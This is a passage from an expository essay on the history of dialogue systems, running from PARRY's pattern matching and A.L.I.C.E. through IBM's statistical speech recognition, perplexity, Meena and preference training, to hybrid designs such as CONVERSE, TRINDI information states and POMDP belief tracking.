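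When the interviewer types "You belong in a hospital," PARRY compares the sentence with its stored patterns, which it classes as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. A remark is malevolent if it threatens physical harm or is intended to cause mental harm, which includes humiliation and subjugation. PARRY counts references to constraint, such as this one, as subjugation, so it classes the sentence as malevolent.

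PARRY then adjusts three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust. Mental harm raises anger. Fear does not rise here because it responds to physical threats, such as "We will give you electric shock". Mistrust depends on both fear and anger, and it also rises.

The program now picks a reply from lists of prepared sentences, based on the class of the remark, the current topic, earlier topics and the levels of anger, fear and mistrust. If anger is high and the other two are moderate, PARRY turns to its list of hostile counterattacks and may answer "Do you know what you are doing?" If the interviewer then says "I would like to help you", the program classes the remark as benevolent and all three levels fall.

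A psychiatrist might well mean the remark about the hospital kindly, but PARRY cannot take that into account. This does no damage in a model of paranoia, because the theory predicts that a paranoid patient would take the remark badly. Few other programs could succeed with such a crude reading of the user's intentions.

By 1974 Colby's group had rebuilt the part of the program that recognizes sentences. The old version ignored word order and looked for a word such as "work" together with "you" or "your", so it took "Does your father's car work?" as a question about the patient's job. *Pattern-Matching Rules for the Recognition of Natural Language Dialogue Expressions* (Colby and Parkison, 1974) describes the replacement, PARRY2. Given "What is your current occupation?", PARRY2 looks up each word in a dictionary of about 1,900 entries, drops "current" because it isn't there, and translates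 the rest into internal synonyms to get WHAT BE YOU JOB, which it can match against a stored pattern. It cuts longer sentences into segments at prepositions, certain verbs and similar words. If a segment matches nothing, PARRY2 leaves out one word at a time and tries again, so it can recognize "What is your main problem?" without a pattern that includes "main".

PARRY2 had about 1,700 patterns for single segments and 500 for combinations of them. Wilks and Catizone attribute 6,000 patterns to PARRY, so they either had a later version in mind or were mistaken. Colby and Parkison credit the idea of cutting sentences into segments to Wilks's work on machine translation. Wilks, who later called PARRY the best conversational program to date, had therefore made a small contribution to it.

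### Was PARRY a theory?

Wilks and Catizone contrast PARRY with the theory-driven programs, and Colby saw its handling of language the same way. He stated the performance-driven position plainly in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1974), writing that his task "was not to develop or apply a linguistic theory". He wanted an algorithm whose replies to an interviewer would strike judges as similar to those of paranoid patients, and he chose pattern matching because parsers were too fragile for live interviews in unrestricted English.

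Yet Colby and Hilf had also claimed that describing the mechanisms they postulated gave "a theoretical explanation of the processes being simulated". Colby's theory was that people in the paranoid mode use strategies to forestall humiliation. He predicted from this that a person desensitized to humiliation would be less prone to those strategies, and he suggested that therapists might try desensitization. By his account, the 1974 program chose its replies according to beliefs, emotions and intentions as well as the input. During each interview it also built up a model of the interviewer, including inferences about the interviewer's competence and helpfulness. This part of PARRY is an explicit account of what speakers believe and want, so it fits the definition of theory-driven work.

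Colby's colleagues continued in the same direction. William Faught wrote a dissertation on a version of the program whose rules could include emotions as conditions, and he focused on what starts and directs the patient's behavior. In his 1981 article *Modeling a paranoid mind*, Colby still presented the program as embodying a theory.

Critics told Colby that his theory made no difference, because the prepared replies sounded so paranoid that any program printing them would be diagnosed as paranoid, whatever rules it followed. He called this "a weighty criticism" and answered it with an experiment. His group made a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random, and psychiatrists rated the interviews for "thought disorder" on a scale from 0 to 9. Real patients averaged 2.99, PARRY 3.78 and the random version 5.94.

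The result refutes the critics' strongest claim, since the same sentences made a much worse simulated patient without the selection rules. But it does not show that the theory of humiliation was responsible. Random replies are usually unrelated to the question, and a psychiatrist may well take that as a sign of thought disorder. Colby does not report a fairer comparison, with a program that kept to the topic but had no levels of fear, anger and mistrust.

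Wilks and Catizone are right about the half of PARRY that recognizes sentences, which has patterns and no theory of language. Colby is right about the half that responds, which contains a theory, though one of paranoia and not of conversation in general. Their disagreement matters because Wilks and Catizone praised PARRY for seeming to have a personality and things it wanted to say, and those qualities come from the responding half. PARRY's success is good evidence that a conversational program can work without a grammar, but much weaker evidence that it can work without any model of what a speaker wants.

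### A.L.I.C.E.

The best-known successor to these programs, A.L.I.C.E. (Artificial Linguistic Internet Computer Entity), was not based on any theory. Richard Wallace released it in 1995, and it later won the Loebner Prize three times. He designed its rule language, AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), so that non-programmers could write rules. Each rule, called a "category", pairs a pattern with a reply template. Patterns may contain wildcards, which match any words, and the program prefers specific matches to general ones.

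What makes AIML more economical than a list of questions and answers is that a template can send a simplified version of the input back to the start:

```
pattern    DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS
template   answer as if the user had typed WHO IS *
```

An author can write many such reductions for the different ways of asking something, and then write the answer once. A category can also depend on the program's previous reply, so that "Yes" gets one response after a question about films and another after a question about pets. Apart from that reply and a few stored facts such as the user's name, A.L.I.C.E. has almost no memory of a conversation. It makes up for this with the number of its categories, which had grown to about 40,000 by the early 2000s, compared with the 50 keywords of ELIZA's largest dictionary.

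Wallace relied on the fact that people say much the same things to a chatbot. He read conversation logs, looked for common inputs that had matched only a very general pattern, and wrote more specific categories for them. This method requires no theory of what a conversation is, because the new categories come from reading what visitors typed.

### What patterns do well

A parser that analyzes a sentence word by word fails when one word is missing from its dictionary. Colby and Parkison thought the great advantage of their method was that it could ignore both words it didn't know and words it knew but didn't need. PARRY2 also tolerated bad typing. It checked for doubled letters, transposed letters and slips to a neighboring key, and its dictionary listed common misspellings such as "yuu". It recognized a sentence in under a second on a computer shared with other users.

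These programs could also always continue the conversation. When nothing matched, PARRY2 could ask the interviewer a question, stay on the topic or bring up a new one. An interview that Colby and Hilf reprint shows how much this helps. Asked to say something about himself, PARRY, as the patient, says that he went to the race track at Bay Meadows a while back. The psychiatrist asks what happened there, and PARRY mentions crooked gambling. Asked about the gambling, he brings up gangsters with too much power in the country. PARRY supplies the subject for three turns in a row, although the psychiatrist asks all the questions.

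Wilks and Catizone took this to be the main lesson of PARRY and applied it to CONVERSE. They give two reasons why it works. The first is that people seem human in conversation partly because they appear to want to achieve something by talking. The second is that a user who is busy following the program's story has fewer chances to ask questions that would expose it. They name RACTER, a later program, as PARRY's only real rival, and say it was so zany that many people didn't want to interrupt it. The second reason explains how a program can be entertaining while understanding very little. Wilks and Catizone acknowledge, however, that users soon realize they are talking to a program if it never responds to what they say.

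Pattern programs also improve through use. Weizenbaum recommended starting with a modest script and letting it grow with experience, and he seems to have done so himself. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum (1923-2008)*, a web page about the recovered printout, most of the keywords it examines in a script of March 1965 reappear unchanged in the published script, which also has new kinds of rule. PARRY2's builders made its dictionary from thousands of interviews that people had typed to earlier versions. When PARRY2 misinterpreted a sentence, a human operator could have it store a new pattern immediately. An operator who couldn't remember the name of the right response function could rephrase the sentence until PARRY2 recognized it, and the program would then supply the name.

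### What patterns cost

None of this lets a program draw conclusions. Weizenbaum held that the test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, not whether they can keep a conversation going. ELIZA could not pass this test because it discarded almost everything the user typed. He wanted a later version to notice when a user who had claimed to be unmarried mentioned a wife, and to infer that the user might be widowed or divorced. He also saw that ELIZA's success depended on hiding its misunderstandings, as its therapist did with replies like "Please go on", whereas a useful program would have to reveal them so that the user could correct them.

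Colby and Hilf listed similar gaps in PARRY. It needed a store of beliefs from which to make inferences, and it could not examine or report its own states. Unlike SHRDLU, which could explain why it had moved a block, the 1972 PARRY could not have told an interviewer why it was angry. Colby later argued that a model of a paranoid patient has to be paranoid, a patient and a person, and that PARRY met the first two requirements but had too little knowledge to meet the third. He doubted that more facts would fix this, because experience with other programs had shown that adding facts without better rules for using them could make performance worse.

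A rule that links the pattern "The * to *" with a table of platforms could produce the Toronto clerk's answer, "Platform 6", for the passenger to Vancouver. But it would give the same reply to a passenger standing on platform 6 who wanted to know whether the train was late. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to anticipate the second passenger and write another rule, and then do the same for the next exception.

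Rebuilding PARRY took a lot of work and seems to have improved it modestly. Colby reports that judges rated linguistic comprehension on a scale from 0 to 9 and gave PARRY2 an average of 5.48, compared with 5.25 for an earlier version and 7.42 for human patients. The rebuilding closed about a tenth of the gap between the earlier version and the patients.

PARRY's task was also narrower than it looks. Colby and Parkison say that psychiatrists learn to ask certain questions in certain ways and raise only a few hundred standard topics, and that the slow teletype kept their sentences short. Members of the public who used PARRY over the ARPA network had no such training, but its patterns still came from a naturally limited subject, much as the Toronto clerk's short list of goals came from a railway station. Both programs succeeded partly because their settings were well chosen.

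Little of the work therefore carries over to a new task. The matching program does, and Weizenbaum's could run scripts in Welsh and German. Colby likewise offered PARRY's recognizer to any system that takes ordinary language as input. But PARRY's patterns are about hospitals, bookies and the Mafia, and someone building a travel agent would have to replace nearly all of them. A.L.I.C.E. did a little better because Wallace gave its categories away, so other people could start a chatbot with its small talk already in place, though this didn't help with tasks like booking a ticket.

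Later designers of pattern languages focused on making rules quicker to write. Bruce Wilcox, whose chatbot Suzette won the Loebner Prize in 2010, released his language ChatScript the following year. He made its rules as short as he could, because the size of a hand-written chatbot depends on how fast its author can write rules.

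## Patterns learned from recorded text

A program that counts regularities in recorded text finds more patterns when given more text and computing power, so it is not limited, as ChatScript is, by how fast an author can write. Engineers first made this approach work in speech recognition, and the LLMs of 2026 still use much of what they developed.

### Speech recognition at IBM

Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, came to IBM for the summer of 1972 and ended up running its new speech recognition group. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) wrote that IBM feared its customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and that speech recognition promised to use a lot of it.

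The group treated recognition as a problem of recovering a message from a noisy signal. A speaker has a string of words W in mind, and speaking turns it into a sound A. The recognizer looks for the words that best explain the sound:

> best W = the W that maximizes P(A | W) × P(W)

P(A | W) is the probability that the words W would produce the sound A, and P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words. IBM called the first the "acoustic model" and the second the "language model", and both names are still in use. The language model resolves cases where the sound is ambiguous. "Recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound much alike, but people say the first far more often.

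At first the group took its sentences from a small artificial grammar, so it knew every P(W) exactly. Around 1978 it moved to IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and had to get the probabilities from somewhere. The linguist Stan Petrick offered to "just make a little grammar", and never did. Instead the group used trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it:

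> P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂)

If the letters contain "the next" 200 times and "the next meeting" 30 times, the estimate for "meeting" is 0.15. If they never contain "the next zeppelin", the estimate for "zeppelin" is zero, and the recognizer will get the phrase wrong however clearly someone says it. The group therefore blended the trigram frequency with two cruder ones, how often the word follows "next" and how often it occurs at all.

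Jelinek and his colleagues were "sure" that grammar would do better than trigrams. They tried using the parts of speech of the preceding words, which didn't help. They also paid the University of Lancaster to parse a large number of English sentences by hand, so that a program could learn a grammar from the results, and they preferred ordinary native speakers to linguists for the job. Jelinek is famous for saying that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist, but his group did want linguistic knowledge, in the form of data from which a program could estimate probabilities.

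In 1987 the group began applying the same formula to translation, with French text replacing sound as the input. It estimated the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French. Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, presents this work as defying Noam Chomsky, who had called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion. The work's success led Wilks and Catizone to hope in 1999 that corpora could be as useful for dialogue.

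### Next-word prediction and perplexity

An LLM does the same job as IBM's trigrams, but it uses far more than two words of context. During training, a program shows the network a passage and has it assign a probability to every possible next word. The program then checks how much probability went to the word that really came next, and adjusts the network's weights to raise that figure slightly. It repeats this across the whole corpus. Nobody has to mark the right answers, because the text contains them. (The units are really "tokens", which are often pieces of words.)

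Jelinek's group coined the term "perplexity" for the difficulty of a recognition task. Researchers now use it mainly to grade models. For a text of T words it is

> perplexity = 2^H, where H = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(word | the words before it)

Suppose a model predicts three words, and it gave the words that actually occur probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as for guessing among four equally likely words. Confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. If the model had given the third word a probability of only 1/1024, its negative logarithm would have been 10 instead of 3, and the perplexity would have been about 20.

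In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity, which is the average before it is converted to perplexity. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the calculation uses natural logarithms instead of base 2, so the example's log-perplexity is about 1.39. Figures are comparable only if the models predicted the same text, divided into the same units.

Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, interprets each negative logarithm in the formula as the number of bits needed to store the corresponding word for someone who has the same model, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. This helps explain how predicting words could teach a network about more than wording. A network that has learned that trains leave from platforms can store a conversation at a station in fewer bits. Whether it also represents trains and platforms in any fuller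 sense is a separate dispute.

### Conversation as prediction

Vinyals and Le (2015) applied next-word prediction to dialogue in *A Neural Conversational Model*. Their network took one person's words as input and produced the reply one word at a time. They trained one version on about 30 million words of chats from a computer helpdesk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. On the helpdesk chats, the network reached a perplexity of 8, against 18 for a model that counted short word sequences, as IBM's did. On the subtitles, the figures were 17 and 28.

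A network trained on helpdesk chats could troubleshoot a failed connection by asking for the operating system and the error message and then suggesting a login page. But after one user said the machine ran Linux, the network asked whether it ran Windows XP or Windows 7. A network trained on subtitles correctly answered that a cat has a tail and cannot fly, but also answered that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two. Human judges compared this second network's answers to 200 questions with those of the chatbot Cleverbot. They preferred the network's answers on 97 questions and Cleverbot's on 60, and tied or disagreed on the rest.

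This network called itself a lawyer and then a doctor, the contradiction that Cohen held against chatbots. Vinyals and Le attributed it to the simplicity of the model and the data. The subtitles probably explain much of it. They contain lines by thousands of characters, so a network can learn from them how somebody in a film might answer "what is your job?" without learning to answer consistently as one person. PARRY had less trouble of this kind because Colby's group wrote its replies for a single simulated patient. Vinyals and Le also named a deeper problem, that people talk to exchange information over a whole conversation, while the network was trained to predict the next sentence.

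Their network was more general. Most of the questions they printed did not appear in its training data, and nobody had written a rule for any of them.

Google built Meena to find out how far size alone would improve the method. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 2.6 billion adjustable weights on 40 billion words of social media conversation, and gave it up to seven earlier turns as context. They then asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit almost any statement, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. They needed the second question because a trivial program that said only "I don't know" and "ok" was judged to make sense 70% of the time.

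The average of the two percentages was 86 for people talking to one another, 72 for Meena and 56 for Mitsuku. Mitsuku, a chatbot with hand-written rules, had won the Loebner Prize five times, but Google tested its public version, not the one that competed. Filtering Meena's replies and tuning how it chose among them raised its average to 79.

Adiwardana and colleagues also tested many versions of Meena that differed in size and amount of training. Versions with lower perplexity got better ratings, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in ratings. This surprised them, because earlier automatic measures had agreed poorly with human judgment. It meant that engineers could improve a chatbot by lowering its perplexity, which a computer can calculate in minutes. But all the versions had learned from the same data, so the result is much weaker evidence about systems built in different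 ways. Adiwardana and colleagues also did not know whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities.

Even with Meena, a good conversational reply was evidently not the most predictable one. A search for the most probable replies to "Why do you like the ocean?" found strings like "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The replies became varied and interesting when Meena drew twenty candidates at random and kept the most probable of those. The judges also scored replies one at a time, so a high score did not rule out Cohen's complaint that such a system only imitates a dialogue. Meena told one user that it had wanted to see *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, which was a sensible and specific reply, but its designers could point to no record of such a wish.

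### Training on human preferences

A network trained only to predict text continues whatever it receives. Given a quiz question, it may well produce another, since quiz questions often come in lists. *A Survey of the Evolution of Language Model-Based Dialogue Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of training that OpenAI added to fix this as it developed ChatGPT. The first continues the prediction training on examples of instructions with good responses, which teaches the network to answer. The second is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, with the rewards based on people's judgments. Usually, people compare several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the training program adjusts the LLM towards answers that the second network scores highly. The survey notes that automated systems can also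 supply the feedback.

Human ratings were used to check Meena, which had been trained on a different objective. LLMs were later trained to maximize such ratings, a very literal form of the performance-driven approach. The statistical dialogue managers of the 2000s had also learned from rewards, but their designers first had to define the possible states of the conversation, which LLMs do not require. By Wang and colleagues' account, researchers mostly built separate systems for tasks and for chat until about 2020. LLMs trained on ratings do both well, which ended that separation.

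Raters can reward only what they notice, so a fluent answer with a mistake they miss may score higher than a hesitant but correct one.

### The models of 2026

Laboratories have since turned to rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation is correct. According to Raschka, training on text gives the model knowledge, the later training lets it access that knowledge, and the "harness", the software around the model that runs tools and manages the task, lets it apply what it knows.

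Later training can add a lot to a model's capability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss (log-perplexity) from their training on text, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from the perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November. GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from something other than better text prediction.

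Prediction then began to improve quickly again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Perplexity itself therefore went from falling roughly 2% a year to falling roughly 14%. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of test text was small, but Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation.

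OpenAI's chief scientist thinks these figures track the main source of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but points out that it does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and to be helpful, honest assistants.

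In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that, among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

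None of these figures measures conversation directly. OpenAI tested on its own program code, while Meena was tested on chat, so the evidence for the link that Adiwardana and colleagues found between perplexity and good conversation comes from their experiment, not the newer figures.

### The argument from scale

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes the general case for learned systems over hand-written ones in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective "by a large margin". Computation keeps getting cheaper, but a researcher on a project of two or three years has a roughly fixed supply, so building in human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. Over a longer period the supply grows enormously, and the built-in knowledge tends to get in the way because it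 complicates the program in ways that stop it from using the extra computation. Sutton grants that building in knowledge and making use of computation need not conflict, but thinks that researchers who spend their time on one neglect the other and become attached to the one they chose.

His examples include chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997 to the dismay of people who had tried to encode an understanding of the game, and Go, where the same thing happened twenty years later. He also cites the speech recognition contest that the US defense research agency sponsored in the 1970s. Jelinek's history supports this last example. Jelinek thought the best recognizer in that project was a statistical one by two graduate students, Jim and Janet Baker. Most of the others relied on templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek was not a neutral judge, since IBM, where he worked,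 later hired the Bakers.

A chess program can play itself millions of times and learn from the results because the rules determine who won, but no rule determines who conversed well. DeLong (2025), reposting the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where the set of problems that resemble search and learning ends. Next-word prediction brought conversation into that set because recorded text always shows which word came next, even though it doesn't show whether a reply was good. A network that became very good at predicting the next word turned out to be well on its way to recognizing a good reply.

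The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that human ingenuity had moved into the design of the networks rather than disappeared. Networks that recognize images, for instance, work well partly because people built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with each year's public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved the models as much as a 12-fold increase in computation would have, and better recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The models were small and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. Even so, the result is evidence against reading Sutton as saying that progress comes from computation alone, because much of the gain came from people finding better ways to collect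 and filter text. But it gives little support to the theory-driven side, since choosing good text is very different from writing down how conversation works.

Sutton disagrees with the many people who take LLMs to be the best illustration of the bitter lesson. *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026) reports his view that LLMs depend on a fixed store of human text, imitate people without being able to evaluate their own output, and stop learning once their makers release them. His model case is the Go program AlphaGo, which began by learning from human games. Its successor played against itself and found moves that no human had played. On this view, the text LLMs learn from is also built-in human knowledge, which enters through the corpus instead of through rules. In a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he put LLMs at roughly a quarter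 of intelligence.

Part of this criticism is out of date. Training with checkable rewards lets a model learn from its own attempts, and by late 2026 systems built on LLMs had proved theorems that no person had proved. The point about learning after release still applies, since a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Sutton is also right that text is a human product, but this matters less to his original argument than he suggests, because that argument was against methods that cannot use more computation, and training on text can.

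Sutton's alternative is a reason to hesitate before placing him on the performance-driven side. In July 2026 he left John Carmack's company Keen to found Oak Lab, which is meant to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). In a talk the same month, covered in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), Sutton said he would reserve the word "model" for something that predicts the results of actions and could answer a question like "If I take this job, will I be happy?" His agent would plan with such a model. The Toronto group also wanted its clerk to plan, but it wrote the clerk's knowledge by hand, whereas Sutton wants the agent to discover everything for itself. He thinks this may take five, ten or twenty years.

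### Whether an LLM is a large set of patterns

In one sense an LLM is a descendant of PARRY. PARRY's patterns linked what someone said to what might come next, and an LLM learns to do the same by training on text. Neither has a written grammar or a written account of its subject.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to how the patterns are stored. Anyone could print out and count PARRY2's patterns, but an LLM has no list of patterns, and a list could not do its job. Meena's vocabulary had about 8,000 word pieces. A table with a row for every possible sequence of three would need about 500 billion rows, some 200 times the number of Meena's weights, and Meena could read 128 pieces at once. The same weights therefore had to serve many contexts, including ones that had never occurred before.

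A model that learns patterns from text can also memorize it. Adiwardana and colleagues were surprised to find that Meena could "overfit" its 40 billion words, meaning it kept getting better at the training text while getting worse at new text, and they had to add a safeguard. But Meena also produced replies that they could not find in the data. When a user who had been joking with it about cows at Harvard asked whether horses go there too, Meena replied that horses go to Hayvard. They chose to print this conversation because it was good, so it does not show how Meena usually performed.

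PARRY could only choose among whole sentences that Colby's group had written. An LLM composes its reply piece by piece, basing each piece on the conversation so far.

The lists had the advantage that an operator could correct PARRY2 by adding a pattern, and when it gave a strange answer, someone could find the pattern responsible. No single rule produces an LLM's answer, so nobody can correct the answer by deleting a rule. The model's makers have to train it further, or a user can tell it in plain English what to do differently, which works surprisingly often but is not guaranteed to work.

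Besides its patterns, PARRY had levels of fear, anger and mistrust that governed its choice of reply. Designers do not write such a component into an LLM. Training on preferences serves part of the same purpose by making the LLM's replies consistent in character, but researchers have to find out by experiment what the training puts inside the network to achieve this.

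## Systems that combine the two

PARRY showed that an explicit model and a large set of patterns can work in the same program, each doing a different job. Several groups have since deliberately built on this, choosing a model or patterns for each part of a system.

### CONVERSE

CONVERSE, which won the Loebner Prize in 1997, divided conversation into two jobs, having something to say and listening. Wilks and Catizone thought a good conversationalist does both, and they nicknamed their design "Pushmepullyou" after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

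The system used scripts to steer the conversation, covering 80 topics that included religion, abortion, mobile phones and *The Simpsons*. For each topic, a writer sketched a conversation on paper, then used an editor to enter it and specify which line would follow each kind of answer. Lines ended in a question where possible, to keep the user on the script.

A second module tried to answer the user's questions from a database about the program's character, Catherine, a 26-year-old magazine editor who was born in Britain and lived in New York. The database held her birthday, her star sign, some of her likes and dislikes, and facts about her family, friends and boss.

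Both modules might have a line ready for the same turn, so the designers gave each a weight. Raising a module's weight made it more likely to take control at any given point. Wilks and Catizone suggested that a program could learn the best weights from its own performance, as a neural network does, but they weren't sure that weights were a good model of conversation. They thought weights might suit a computer companion, since people seem to prefer friends and spouses who are a little unpredictable. They thought a program that advised patients on the risks of an operation might do better to answer every question and tell all it knew.

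Their slogan was "big data, small program". The data included a thesaurus for recognizing synonyms, the proper names from a Collins dictionary, and patterns drawn from a large corpus of British conversation. They also used a commercial parser, but it had learned its statistics from a corpus of prose, so they had to modify much of its output before they could use it on dialogue.

In the printed extract from the 1997 contest, Catherine follows her scripts by asking the judge about a news story in which Ellen DeGeneres kissed her partner in front of President Clinton, and then whether Clinton was embarrassed. When the judge says that Clinton has left a lot of people behind, Catherine replies "You really don't like the guy", which fits. When the judge jokes that Clinton deserves to be hotel manager of the year, she says "OK, but what happens now" and moves on to the next part of the script, which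 would have followed almost any remark. The judge never asks her a question, so the extract shows how the system pushes its own topics but almost nothing about how it listens.

Wilks and Catizone knew that listening was the weaker half of CONVERSE. Its database could store facts about the judge, but it had no way to reason about the judge's point of view. They planned to add ViewGen, a model of other agents' beliefs, which keeps a separate environment for what each agent believes and wants. ViewGen fills a new environment by "ascription", assuming by default that other people believe what the system believes. If Catherine believes that Clinton is president, ViewGen assumes that the judge does too, so nobody has to enter that belief for each new judge. If the judge said "I think it may all be a publicity stunt", ViewGen would add that to the judge's environment but not to Catherine's.

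The chatbots that won later Loebner Prizes mostly used only one of the two approaches. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (Pereira, Coheur and colleagues, 2016) reprints part of a conversation with the 2014 winner, Rose, a chatbot that Bruce Wilcox wrote in ChatScript. Rose remembers the judge's name and country but says that a kitten is bigger than a cat. The 2012 winner, Chip Vivant, used WordNet, Wikipedia and a database of common-sense facts to answer questions such as whether an orange is larger than the moon. Pereira and colleagues define a chatbot as a program that mimics conversation rather than understanding it, so they conclude that Chip Vivant wasn't one. They favor bringing the two fields together, but their definition excludes any program that reasons.

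### The information state

*Information state and dialogue management in the TRINDI Dialogue Move Engine Toolkit* (Larsson and Traum, 2000) proposed a common framework in which designers could write down either kind of theory, or a mixture, and compare the results. A dialogue's "information state" is whatever distinguishes it from other dialogues at a given moment. To specify a system, a designer decides what the state contains and what data structures hold it. The designer then lists the moves that can change it, writes rules for how each move does so, and picks a strategy for choosing among rules when several apply.

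Their example has two moves, asking and answering. The state has a private part, with the system's own beliefs and an agenda of things to do, and a shared part, with the beliefs that both parties are taken to hold, the latest move, and a stack of questions under discussion. One exchange changes it as follows:

| Moment | System's agenda | Questions under discussion | Shared beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
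| Before the exchange | Raise the question of the destination | None | None |
| System: "Where do you want to go?" | Empty | What is the destination? | None |
| User: "Malvern" | Empty | None | The destination is Malvern |

The rule behind the second row applies when the latest move was asking a question and raising that question was at the top of the agenda. It takes the item off the agenda and puts the question on the stack. Another rule checks whether the user's answer fits the question on top of the stack. If it does, the rule removes the question and adds the answer to the shared beliefs. The system can therefore interpret the one-word reply "Malvern" as meaning that the user wants to go to Malvern, because the question it answers was on the stack.

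Larsson and Traum claimed that their framework combines the advantages of two approaches that researchers usually treated as opposites. A network of permitted moves is easy to build but rigid, while a planner is flexible but hard to follow and hard to fit into a practical system. The framework can represent either one as an information state. For a network, the state needs only the number of the current node, and for a planner it holds beliefs, intentions and plans. A designer can also start with a stack of questions, add intentions later, and use probabilities in the strategy for choosing rules.

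The framework fits everything because it makes few claims about conversation. It can express both a planner and a flowchart, so it cannot by itself show which is better. Larsson and Traum acknowledged this and offered it as a way to find out by experiment. The sample theory also treats a question as common ground as soon as the system has asked it. Traum later listed eleven responses that a more careful system might give after hearing "Boston" in reply to the same question. They range from "When would you like to go?", which takes the answer as settled, through "Boston or Austin?" to "Please repeat that." To choose among them, a system needs some measure of how sure it is.

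### Keeping several guesses at once

Telephone systems could not be certain what callers had said. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reports that the recognizer in commercial systems at AT&T got about 92% of yes-or-no answers right, but only about 78% of answers naming a city and state. A single error could ruin a call. In one recorded conversation, a travel system asked for the caller's name, recognized the answer as "Athens in Akron", and asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or in Greece. The caller said "Neither", the system didn't understand that either, and after several more turns the caller had to start over.

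A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of acting without being able to see the true state of things. In a telephone system, the hidden state includes what the caller wants and what the caller really said, and the system observes only the recognizer's report. It therefore keeps a probability for every possible state. Researchers call this set of probabilities the "belief state". After each turn the system updates it by Bayes' rule, which Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, write in a form equivalent to this:

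> new b(s′) = η × P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × old b(s)

Here b(s) is the probability that the state is s, a is what the system just said or did, and o is the recognizer's output. The sum on the right adjusts the old probabilities for the chance that the state has changed, for instance because the caller has switched to another city. The factor to its left is the probability of getting this output if the new state were s′. The constant η rescales the results to add up to 1. IBM's formula for speech recognition has the same structure, with the old belief in place of the language model.

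Suppose a caller wants to go to either Boston or Austin, the two are equally likely at first, and the caller doesn't change plans. The recognizer reports the right city 70% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time. It reports "Boston" twice:

| | Boston | Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First report, before rescaling | 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| First report, rescaled | 0.70 | 0.30 |
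| Second report, before rescaling | 0.70 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Second report, rescaled | 0.84 | 0.16 |

A third report of "Boston" would raise the figure to about 0.93, while a report of "Austin" would bring it back to 0.70.

Most commercial systems of the time evaluated each report separately, accepting it if the recognizer's confidence was above some threshold and otherwise discarding it. Williams gives a case in which the recognizer returns the right answer twice, both times with confidence below the threshold. The conventional system discards both reports, whereas a POMDP system combines the evidence from them. A POMDP system can also use the recognizer's second guesses. If the right city comes second on the list twice, behind a different wrong city each time, it ends up as the most probable city.

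The arithmetic assumes that the recognizer's mistakes are independent. If it mishears a particular caller's "Austin" as "Boston" every time, the second report adds no information, and 0.84 is much too high.

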